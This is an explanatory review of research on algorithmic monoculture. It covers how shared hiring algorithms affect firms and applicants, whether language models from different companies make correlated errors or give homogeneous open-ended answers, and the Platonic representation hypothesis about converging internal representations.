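In this model, firms do better with independent scores than with a shared algorithm. When there are many firms, a strong applicant's highest score will almost always beat a weak applicant's highest score, even if each firm's scores are quite unreliable. Together, the firms hire almost only the best people, without sharing any information. With a shared algorithm, adding firms doesn't reduce the errors. The result depends on very large scoring errors being rare, since otherwise a high score might only reflect an error in the applicant's favor.

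Applicants do better on average with the shared algorithm, because anybody who clears the cutoff at one firm clears it at all of them and can take the job they like best. With independent scores, more people have to settle for a lower choice. But a strong applicant whom independent firms would almost certainly hire can go without a job if the shared algorithm underrates them. Independent scoring, however, favours people who can apply to many firms, because extra applications help only when firms score independently.

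In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), the philosopher Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 model, argue that the common objections to monoculture are weak. One objection is that a shared algorithm is more likely to shut out an entire social group. Hedden and Raghavan respond that this depends on what biases the algorithms have, and they see no reason to think that one set of assumptions about those biases is generally more realistic. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, a biased shared algorithm could rank every member of some group in the bottom ten, and 90 separate algorithms seem far less likely to all do so. But separate algorithms can leave a person jobless without ranking them near the bottom. Someone whom all 90 firms rank second gets no job if each firm's first choice is a different person.

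They take the argument about lost information more seriously, but point out that a shared algorithm could combine the judgments of many separate ones. In their simulations with 1,000 applicants, a shared ranking based on the average of all the firms' scores chose better people than independent firms did, while an ordinary shared ranking did worst. The advantage of independence also shrinks if the separate decision-makers make correlated errors, as human recruiters often do. It is unclear whether anybody would build the combined algorithm, because its designer would first have to collect the separate opinions of the many hiring managers whose judgments it would replace.

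The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that a shared algorithm may stop people from discovering good options. Suppose a talented applicant does badly in a first job through bad luck. If all employers learn from the same records, they may never give that person another chance, whereas employers with separate records might. In simulations of repeated hiring, employers who began with different information made better choices over time than employers who began with the same information. A combined algorithm that started with everybody's information did better than both. Hedden and Raghavan add that many online platforms already try uncertain options on purpose, which reduces the problem.

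None of this counts against the evidence that shared algorithms make outcomes more alike. Hedden and Raghavan deliberately consider an extreme case in which every firm uses the same ranking, and ask whether even that would be so bad. Their reply about exclusion also depends on the number of places being fixed. It works for jobs, and roughly for university admissions and loans, but not for the products that Toups and colleagues tested. When a speech recognizer fails for one person, that doesn't make it work for someone else, so if every product fails for the same people, more people have no product that works.

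Competitors can also share an algorithm and still act differently when they want things that only one of them can have. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) considers firms that all interview the applicants with the highest shared scores. Each firm will lose most of those applicants to other employers, so it can have good reason to look further down the list. Hedden and Raghavan expect something similar in drug development, where only one company can patent a given compound. Even if every company ranked compounds with the same algorithm, they would still have a reason to pursue different ones.

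## Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

Companies that license the same screening tool share its mistakes. A company can try to avoid this by using a different developer's model than its rivals do, but that helps only if the two models fail on different cases. Researchers have tested this mostly with multiple-choice questions, which have a known right answer. Models from different companies give the same wrong answer far more often than random guessing would produce. It is much less clear how much of this agreement comes from similarity between the models and how much from the questions.

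### Correcting for chance

Since accurate models often agree simply by being right, a measure of similarity has to correct for accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their errors are independent. Both will be right on 81% of the questions (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong on 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so their results will match on 82%. If the results in fact match on 88%, the models have covered 6 of the 18 percentage points between independence and perfect agreement:

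(0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

Researchers call this figure error consistency. It is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always succeed and fail together. Without the correction, two independent models with 90% accuracy would look far more alike than two with 50% accuracy, whose results match on only half the questions.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) modifies error consistency, which depends only on whether each model was right and so counts two different wrong answers as agreement. The new measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), counts them as disagreement. If two models each get half of a set of four-option questions right, always succeed on the same questions, and never choose the same wrong answer, their error consistency is 1, the maximum. Their CAPA is only 0.25, because they chose the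 same option half of the time and equally accurate independent models would have done so a third of the time.

CAPA also accounts for the probability a model assigns to each option. If one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, their top choices differ although their judgments are almost identical. CAPA therefore defines observed agreement as how often two models would match if each picked its answer at random according to its own probabilities. Goel and colleagues calculate expected agreement for two hypothetical independent models that are as accurate as the real ones and spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. This assumes that every question is equally hard and every wrong option equally tempting, which is not true of real tests.

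### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure: how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. The answers come from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's covers open-weight models, many of them adapted from other developers' models, while Stanford's HELM includes the main commercial models. The last three rows of the table give the estimated effects, in percentage points, of features that a pair of models may share.

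| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Options per question | Mostly 10 | 4 |
| Same wrong answer, expected from random choice | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Same wrong answer, observed | 42.3% | 60% |
| Effect of sharing a company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Effect of sharing a base architecture | +7.6 | No data |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5 | +14 |

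Two models are more likely to make the same mistakes if they share a company or an architecture, but this effect is small compared with the gap between observed and random agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two typical models with different companies and architectures still chose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. Buying from a different company therefore seems to offer limited protection against shared mistakes.

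Models from different companies may also share an origin. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, which were about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the models, but such close agreement is hard to explain if the models are unrelated.

The researchers then simulated a job market with 60 real résumés and 20 language models. Each firm used a randomly chosen model to score the applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had picked interviewees at random, the figure would have been 0.3% (0.75 multiplied by itself 20 times), and if all had used one model, it would have been about 75%. Separate recruiters would also agree about some applicants, though,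 so the figure would be above 0.3% even without language models. When each firm had a single job to fill and applicants could choose between offers, the people who found work got better matches on average if the firms shared a model, as Peng and Garg's theory predicts.

Exclusion by every model may be less common in other settings. Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks and found real similarity among them, but few people whom every model failed. Rewording the instructions introduced some variety, even with a single model.

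### Are more capable models more alike?

The accuracy effect in the table may be a sign of convergence. Goel and colleagues looked for a similar trend among 130 models that developers had uploaded to the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA score with the others in its group, leaving out any from the same developer. On both sets of questions, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

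Comparing only models from different developers rules out the possibility that a company's best models resemble each other because it trained them in the same way. Shared data, or one company distilling another's model, could still explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, so post-training may contribute to it.

Another possible explanation is that as models become more accurate, their remaining mistakes are mostly on the trickiest questions, where one wrong option may be especially tempting. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that neither their measure nor CAPA accounts for this. Goel and colleagues did check whether harder questions produced more similarity, but they found only a slight increase and concluded that difficulty was not an important part of the trend.

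Shared errors matter when developers use one model to grade another, because a judge that would have made the same mistake is likely to mark it as correct. Goel and colleagues gave nine judge models written answers from 39 models to mark without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of the answers from a more accurate Llama model.

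### Hard questions and tempting answers

The example of the two models with 90% accuracy shows how much question difficulty could matter. Suppose three quarters of the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model has an independent 60% chance of success on the rest. Each model's accuracy is still 90%. Their results match on all the easy questions and on 52% of the hard ones (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), or 88% of questions overall. The score of 0.33 then comes entirely from the mixture of easy and hard questions.

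Tempting wrong options can have a similar effect on the measure that Kim and colleagues used. If 75% of wrong answers to a typical four-option question go to one option, 15% to another and 10% to the third, two independent models that both err will agree about 60% of the time, which is the rate observed on HELM.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards with a null model that allows for both problems. (Nikhil Garg had also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.) They used item response theory, a method from psychological testing. It gives the probability that a model answers an item correctly as

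Φ(a × θ + d)

where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, a is how strongly success on the item depends on ability, and Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Jo and colleagues treated every answer option as a separate item, which a model gets right by choosing a correct option or by avoiding a wrong one. A tempting wrong option therefore appears in the analysis as a difficult item.

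They estimated all these values from the leaderboard data and subtracted the predicted probability of success from each actual result. If the differences for two models were correlated, the models were more alike than ability and difficulty could explain. The researchers compared this null model with those used in the two 2025 studies and with a version of their own that left out difficulty.

Models on both leaderboards looked strongly correlated before Jo and colleagues accounted for question difficulty. Once they did, most of the excess agreement shrank, and some pairs went from a strong positive correlation to a slightly negative one. On HELM, differences in model ability and question difficulty left little agreement unexplained.

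Researchers should not simply use the null model that fits the data best, because one with enough adjustable parts can explain away any similarity. It could include a separate hidden feature for every combination of successes and failures in the data, and it would then reproduce the results exactly. Jo and colleagues proved that such a null model always exists, even for a set of identical models. They also showed on the leaderboard data that excess correlation falls towards zero as the null model gains more dimensions of ability. Researchers therefore have to choose a null model by deciding which causes of agreement should count as similarity.

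Whether to adjust for question difficulty depends on what the result is for. A hospital that wants a second model to catch the first one's mistakes should care about every shared failure, including those on cases that are hard for everyone. Somebody asking whether AI systems are becoming one type has good reason to adjust for difficulty, since even very different systems may fail on an extremely hard question. But some wrong answers may be likely only among models with similar training, and an analysis that attributes those errors to difficulty will remove some of the similarity it was meant to find.

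### How a uniform population hides its sameness

The second experiment by Jo and colleagues shows that this is a serious problem. Nobody had measured the difficulty of the questions separately, so the researchers had to estimate it from how often the same models failed. If the models are near-copies that all fail on a question, the question will look hard, and their shared failure will look like chance.

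To demonstrate the effect, the researchers trained 57 simple models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees, and the rest used two other methods. The random forests were similar by design. Yet when the researchers analysed them alone, their errors seemed almost uncorrelated, because the analysis had classed many cases as very easy or very hard. The similarity appeared only when the researchers added the other kinds of model, which got some cases right that the random forests got wrong.

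The same thing happened with HELM. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared to have little in common, although they probably share designs and training data. The correlation among them increased as the researchers added other companies' models. Similarly, all the models in HELM may have more in common than the analysis shows. If every major company's models share certain blind spots, those blind spots would not show up when the models are compared with each other.

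So the low correlations on HELM have two possible explanations, and the data fit both. The models may be close to independent once difficulty is taken into account, or they may be so similar that their shared failures are counted as difficulty. When Jo and colleagues allowed for two kinds of ability instead of one, HELM's models still fell along a single line from weak to strong, which also fits both explanations.

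The results were clearer in the Hugging Face data, which cover a more varied set of models. The models formed two clusters that seemed to follow developer and model family, and had little to do with overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that some real similarity remains on this leaderboard. Because that similarity is among related models, it gives little support to the idea that models from unrelated developers are coming to make the same mistakes.

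### Forecasting errors

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, went beyond multiple-choice tests and asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of "yes" for 568 questions about world events whose outcomes were already known. Spiro defined a model's error as its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. Some of the answers had probably appeared in the models' training data, but the correlation was still 0.78 after excluding the questions where this seemed likely.

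Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise". The correlation is much weaker evidence for this than it looks, because both errors in each pair are measured against the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and each name a random probability between 0 and 1, and half of the events happen. Both forecasts will be too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't, so their errors will have a correlation of 0.75 even though the forecasts are unrelated. The human range comes from earlier research, so the study also doesn't show how people would have scored on these questions by the same method.

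All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This shared bias is more informative, but three models are too few to show a general tendency. A better test of similarity would compare the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't, so that the outcome could not produce a correlation.

### Newer models

The newest models in the study by Kim and colleagues date from about 2024, and Jo and colleagues reused the same leaderboards. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model picked the better of two responses to a question, and the researchers compared its choices with reference labels. They used 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a general dataset, and 300 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

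| Models acting as judges | Accuracy, general | Error correlation, general | Accuracy, safety | Error correlation, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 65% | 0.29 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 65% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 71% | 0.60 |

The three leading models come from different companies, but on the general dataset they made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues calculate that the average of three judges with a correlation of 0.56 is about as uncertain as the average of 1.4 independent judges. Across all six commercial models, pairs from different companies were about as correlated as pairs of Gemini models (0.42 against 0.40). The errors of commercial models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of open-weight models.

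This seems to support the claim that more capable models err more alike. Hossain and colleagues also tried to adjust for how hard each pair was, which they estimated from the open-weight models' results. The correlation among the commercial models on the general dataset hardly changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. But the open-weight models were right only 66% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%, so their results are a poor measure of what a much stronger model finds hard. Their errors were also almost uncorrelated with those of the commercial models, so adjusting for them could not have changed much.

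Mistakes in the reference labels are another possible cause. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and two judges are marked wrong on all of those items but otherwise make errors independently. If each judge's measured accuracy is 60%, the bad labels produce an error correlation of only 0.06. If it is 92%, the correlation is 0.48, because the bad labels now account for half of each judge's apparent errors. A fixed number of bad labels could therefore make models look more alike as they improve. Hossain and colleagues changed some labels at random and found little effect, but they tested this on the open-weight judges, for which bad labels matter least. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions among the possible reasons that GPT-4.1 and three other models all failed the same six of 46 graduate-level questions.

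*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) is a broader study, covering 38 versions of recent models and ten sets of questions. For each pair of models, it used the other 36 to estimate how popular each wrong answer is among models in general, and so how often the pair would share wrong answers by chance. Pairs still shared more wrong answers than that, by an average of about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The correction doesn't allow for two models failing on the same questions because those questions are hard, so the figure may be too high. It may also be too low, because when all 38 models choose the same wrong answer for the same reason, that agreement is counted as chance.

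The excess varied between pairs. Tieman and Markou had each model write answers to open-ended prompts and used a compression program to measure how much structure two models' texts had in common. The excess was 0.086 for the pairs with the least in common and 0.167 for the pairs with the most. The similarity of two models' ordinary writing thus gives some indication of whether they will fail together on a test.

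Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found much less overlap. The paper looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together for reasons other than overall skill. The largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, which stayed with the letters when Ali moved the options around. This pattern depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B. After Ali removed the effect of letter preference, the remaining pattern was barely detectable, and Ali traced it to the same model and two pairs of near-duplicates.

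## Do models give the same answers to open-ended questions?

When models fail the same questions on a test with right answers, the cause could be that the models are alike or that the questions are hard. Open-ended questions avoid this problem. Any tree is a correct answer to "Name a tree", so accuracy and difficulty can't explain why two models both answer "oak". But some answers are popular, and two strangers might also both say "oak". The most useful studies therefore compare models with people, and they find that answers from different companies' models resemble each other more than different people's answers do. Whether models are also becoming more alike depends on how similarity is measured.

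### How researchers compare texts

Most of these studies use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Its developers train it to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. To compare two embeddings, researchers multiply the numbers in matching positions and add up the results. They then divide by the length of each list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives

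(3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96

This figure, the cosine similarity, is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and usually close to 0 for unrelated texts. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, or 0.04 here. Embedding models differ in how far apart they place texts, so their scores aren't comparable.

### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which tested more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, on a sample drawn from 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. Each model answered the same request 50 times. Language models choose words partly at random, so these answers could have varied widely. Yet in 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

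Different models also gave similar answers. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For each request, the researchers picked out the 50 most similar answers from the 1,250 that the 25 models had given. These 50 came from about eight models on average, whereas all of them would have come from one model if every model had its own distinctive answer.

Jiang and colleagues compared these scores with the similarity between answers to different requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that this baseline is too low. Two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. The critics had another model, Claude Fable 5, label the main idea in each answer from 43 of the original models. Answers to the same request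 that expressed different ideas still had a median similarity of 0.70. A score of 0.71 between two models is therefore weak evidence that their answers express the same ideas.

Some of the effect remained under this stricter test. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, depending on how the critics separated the ideas, compared with at least 61% of pairs from the same model in the original study.

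Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the study's most famous example. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 25 models' metaphors about time fell into two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled metaphors from 43 models, they found a river in 90% and weaving in only 3%. The two-cluster description was wrong, but it understated how much the models concentrated on a single idea. Time also produced some of the least varied answers among the twelve subjects Schaeffer and colleagues tried, which made it an unusually favourable example for finding similarity. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the example can't show that models are less varied than people.

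### Models compared with people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. The tasks were to list unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a fork; to write a chain of words in which each word brings the next to mind; and to name ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. The main comparison used seven models from different companies. The table gives the average cosine distance between two participants' answers.

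| Test | Between models | Between people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models' answers were much more alike than the people's on every test, although individually they were about as original. Part of the difference may come from how models write, because the researchers embedded each participant's list of uses as a single text, and shared phrasing could make two lists look similar. When they kept only one-word uses, the gap halved, with an average distance of 0.708 between models and 0.850 between people.

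Models from different companies were almost as similar to each other as models from the same company. On a longer version of the uses test, the average distance between models was 0.441 for five of Meta's Llama models and 0.445 for the unrelated models. Whatever made these models alike was therefore mostly common to the industry.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 390 requests in 13 languages. The average similarity was 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people, and the models' answers were more alike than the people's in every language except Basque. But the models' answers were about four times as long, which could affect the scores. Shortening the texts barely changed the result for repeated answers from one model, but the researchers did not run this check on answers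 from different models.

The same pattern can carry over into human writing. Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same* describes a study by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which writers who used GPT-4 produced more creative stories than people working alone, but their stories were more alike.

### One word at a time

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoided embeddings by asking models for one-word answers, which either match or don't. The October 2026 version covers 105 models, up from 44 in the first versions, and most of them answered 96 prompts eight times each. Asked to "pick a word", the models said "serendipity" 46% of the time. They named oak in 95% of their answers about trees and a hammer in 95% of their answers about tools. For 28 of the 96 prompts, at least 80% of the answers were the same.

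The 87 models from major laboratories were slightly more uniform than the full set, so small or unusual models did not cause the uniformity. Models that didn't give the most common answer also tended to give the same alternative. When asked to name a condiment, for example, models that didn't name ketchup named mustard 91% of the time.

Parikh compared models' answers in 20 categories with surveys in which American students had listed examples of each. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average, but only 36% of the students' first answers. For trees, 31% of students listed oak first. The students were a fairly narrow group, so a broader sample would probably have varied more. Countries were the clearest exception. Two thirds of the students named their own country, the United States, while the models named it twice in 820 answers.

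Oak is no more correct than maple, so the models can't have agreed because they had all found the right answer. They also weren't simply repeating the most common words. Their most frequent answer was the most common word in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories. For example, they named "carrot" most often as a vegetable, though "potato" is a more common word. These results suggest that something about how developers make models, perhaps including post-training, favours particular answers. They don't show that a more capable agent would have any reason to keep those preferences.

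### Three years of models

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested whether models have become more alike over time. They used 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They had each model list uses for ten objects and answer 100 everyday requests from Jiang and colleagues' collection.

The models came out in 27 different months, which the researchers grouped into nine periods of three release months each. Within each period, they calculated the average distance between the answers of every two models from different providers. They then fitted a straight line to the results:

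distance = α + β × period + error

Here α is the starting level, and β is the average change from one period to the next. A negative β means models are becoming more alike.

The average distance fell much more on the uses test, which asks for originality, than on everyday requests. On the uses test, it fell from around 0.50 to below 0.40, and β was −0.0139, which adds up to a fall of about 0.11 from the first period to the last. On everyday requests, it fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, and β was −0.0017.

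To keep providers with many models from dominating these results, Patel and colleagues picked one model at random from each provider in each period, refitted the line, and repeated the process 1,000 times. Every slope was negative on both sets of prompts, so the direction of the trend doesn't depend on which model represents a provider. However, resampling can't make up for the small number of early models. If a provider had only one model in a period, every run used it, and the comparisons that most influenced the line came mostly from the earliest periods.

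The researchers also acknowledge that their method can't detect distillation, shared training data or common training techniques. The trend could therefore reflect a common origin as easily as a common optimum. They collected only one answer from each model per prompt, which gives a limited picture of what the model might say. The periods cover unequal lengths of time because releases became more frequent.

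Parikh's results give less support to a general trend. The census scores each model by how unexpected its answers are, given what the other models said. An answer scores about 1 bit if half of the other models' answers match it, and about 2 bits if a quarter do. Among 58 models from six major developers, later releases tended to score lower (the correlation between release order and score was −0.27). But developers release both large and small models, and when Parikh compared models of similar size, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily be chance. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional with later releases, while several of the newest Claude models were less conventional than earlier ones.

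### Similar meaning in different forms

A single embedding score can also hide changes that go in opposite directions. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two answers with an embedding similarity of 0.85. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated their similarity at 2 overall, 3 for meaning and 1 for form. Across 90 pairs of answers, embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with people's ratings of meaning and 0.14 with their ratings of form. Matching the answers sentence by sentence raised the correlation with ratings of meaning to 0.61.

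Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 recent models on 25 measures, including meaning, vocabulary, grammar and layout. For each measure they calculated

(R − B) ÷ (R − W)

where R is the average distance between randomly chosen answers, B is the distance between different models' answers to the same prompt, and W is the distance between one model's repeated answers to it. A score of 1 means that switching models adds no more variety than asking the same model again. A score of 0 means that different models' answers are no closer than random ones.

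The researchers studied change over time using 15 open-weight models, one from each of five families in each year from 2024 to 2026. A negative change in the table means the families became more alike.

| Measure | Similarity score, 18 models | Change in distance between models, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.905 | −10.0% |
| Meaning, sentence by sentence | 0.805 | +9.6% |
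| Use of lists | 0.700 | −39.8% |
| Wording in common (ROUGE-L) | 0.505 | +3.2% |
| Variety of vocabulary | 0.332 | +78.0% |
| Opening phrases | 0.115 | +85.1% |
| Closing phrases | 0.101 | +169.0% |

The models expressed similar content in different words, and each kept its own way of starting and ending an answer. The embedding score suggests that models converged between 2024 and 2026, as Patel and colleagues found, but 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly showed the models moving apart. Individual models became more repetitive on most measures.

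The count of 14 out of 21 overstates the case against convergence, because it gives a model's closing phrases as much weight as its meaning. Two models that recommend the same plan are alike in an important way, even if only one ends by offering further help. The two measures of meaning are more relevant, but they give conflicting results. The sentence measure matches human judgment better, but the lengths of the models' answers also moved apart by 31.5%. This may explain part of the rise in the sentence measure, since a long answer can contain sentences that have no counterpart in a short one. The study covers only 15 fairly small models, so it can't settle which measure better reflects the trend.

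### Can users or developers make the answers more varied?

Changing how a model picks its words might make its answers more varied. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which is meant to increase variety without making text incoherent, but 81% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.7. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that there is no good evidence that min-p increases variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

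More randomness can make a model look different without giving it different preferences. Parikh tested models at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most likely words. WizardLM-2, one of the least conventional models, fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, the lowest score of all. Many services ignored the setting, so this test did not work for every model. Reasoning before answering also made models more conventional. Among 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, the average score fell from 2.10 bits without reasoning to 1.54 with it.

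Prompts have a clearer effect. When Wenger and Kenett told models to be as original and bold as possible and promised them $200 for the highest score, the average distance between models on the uses test rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 for people. An instruction to be bland and unoriginal also raised it, to 0.492, so some of the increase may have come from changing the prompt rather than from asking for originality.

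Greater distance between answers doesn't necessarily mean more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings of their request for a metaphor, all of which increased variety on most embedding measures. The most effective wordings reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, a change that could be due to chance.

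Asking for something unusual can also produce a new consensus. When Parikh asked 44 models for "an unusual fruit", they named 12 different fruits, compared with 4 when the prompt said "a fruit", but durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers. *IDEAFix* (2026), a study of prompts meant to help models avoid obvious ideas, found that some prompts made individual ideas more novel but left different models' ideas similar to each other.

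Developers can change much more through training. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same pretrained model, but they scored 1.61 and 3.23 bits in the census. Most of that difference disappeared at temperature 0, so the later training mainly made the model spread its answers more widely. Jiang and colleagues recommended changing how models are trained to make their answers less similar, but they did not test any changes. Parikh notes that training methods that reward varied answers now exist. These might make each model less repetitive without making models differ from one another, because two models could learn the same wider range of answers.

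## What does the Platonic representation hypothesis claim?

AI models may be becoming alike internally as well as in their answers and mistakes. In 2024 Huh and colleagues argued that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when developers train them on different data, with different objectives and in different modalities (kinds of data, such as text or images). They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Their paper is a position paper, which argues for a view, and it draws on new experiments, a survey of older ones and some theory.

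The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the outside world only by the shadows it casts on a wall. An AI model's training data are like those shadows. A photograph of an apple and the word "apple" are different records of the same kind of object. A model trained only on photographs and one trained only on text might therefore both learn that apples are more like oranges than like lorries.

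According to the hypothesis, models are growing more similar because each is getting closer to the structure of the world. If so, the similarity reflects a common optimum and not just quirks of the internet that the models have all picked up.

### Comparing models whose numbers don't match

Suppose one model encodes an apple as (1, 0), an orange as (0.8, 0.6) and a lorry as (0, 1), while another encodes them as (0, 0, 1), (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (1, 0, 0). Cosine similarity, which researchers use to compare texts, gives the same results within each model: 0.8 for the apple and the orange, 0.6 for the orange and the lorry, and 0 for the apple and the lorry. Huh and colleagues call the full table of these values a model's kernel, and count two representations as the same if their kernels match.

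Researchers compare a language model with a vision model by checking whether pictures with similar representations in the vision model have captions with similar representations in the language model.

The main measure in the paper is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each item, the researchers find the k closest other items in each model and calculate

neighbours in common ÷ k

Suppose k is 3 and the item is a photograph of a beagle. If one model's closest items are a spaniel, a wolf and a fox, and the other's are a spaniel, a wolf and a cat, the models share two of three neighbours and score 0.67 on that item. The pair's overall score is the average over all items. The score doesn't depend on the order of the neighbours or their distance from the item. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that two unrelated models would score k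 ÷ (n − 1) on average for a set of n items. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, that is about 0.01.

Before using this measure, Huh and colleagues tried centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole of two kernels, and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality. They argue that CKA is too strict, since it may not matter exactly how similar a model's representations of an orange and Bill Gates are. The trend became clearer as they looked at fewer neighbours. Their reasoning is sensible, but it means the evidence is mostly about which things models place close together, and much less about how models arrange everything else. The evidence is also less convincing because they chose this measure after CKA had shown little.

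### Stitching networks together

Researchers had looked for shared representations before by joining parts of different networks. A neural network processes its input in a series of layers. In model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014), researchers connect the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another and train only a small layer between them. If the combined network still works, the later layers can use what the early layers produce. Lenc and Vedaldi found that parts of networks trained on different large photo collections could work together, and that early layers were easier to swap than later ones.

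Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, described two extreme scenarios, "snowflakes", in which every successful network has its own incompatible internals, and "Anna Karenina", in which all successful networks have roughly the same internals, as Tolstoy's happy families are all alike. They used a connecting layer to join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, where one had learned from labelled images and the other from images without labels. The error rate rose by at most about 5 percentage points. It rose much more when the early layers came from an untrained network, so the connecting layer could not account for most of the stitched networks' accuracy.

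These results favour the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which successful networks learn similar representations, over the "snowflakes" scenario, in which each network learns different ones. But the stitched networks had the same architecture and were trained on the same image dataset, which could easily explain their similarity. The conclusion also depends on the test used. CKA, another measure of similarity, gave scores from 0.35 to 0.9 for the same kind of comparison.

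### Seventy-eight vision models

Huh and colleagues first tested whether vision models become more alike as they become more competent. They ran 78 models on 19 image-classification tasks, and counted a task as solved if a model reached at least 80% of the best model's score on it. They measured the models' similarity on 1,000 photographs of places by comparing each photograph's ten nearest neighbours in each model. Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations, while the weak models differed both from the strong ones and from each other.

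The mixture of models makes this hard to interpret. Seventeen were vision Transformers trained in several ways, one was an untrained network, and the other 60 were ResNets, an older type of network. Nine of the ResNets had learned from synthetic images, and another 47 from a range of realistic and synthetic collections. A network that has seen only artificial patterns will probably do badly on ordinary image tasks and also represent photographs in unusual ways. Some of the trend may therefore arise because the better models had all learned from real photographs. Their similarity would then be partly due to a common origin, although one could reply that real photographs are a better record of the world.

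### Pictures and captions

The experiment with pictures and captions is better evidence because the two kinds of model learned from different kinds of data. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, explains the models' similarity by saying that "they're both shadows of the same world" in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026).

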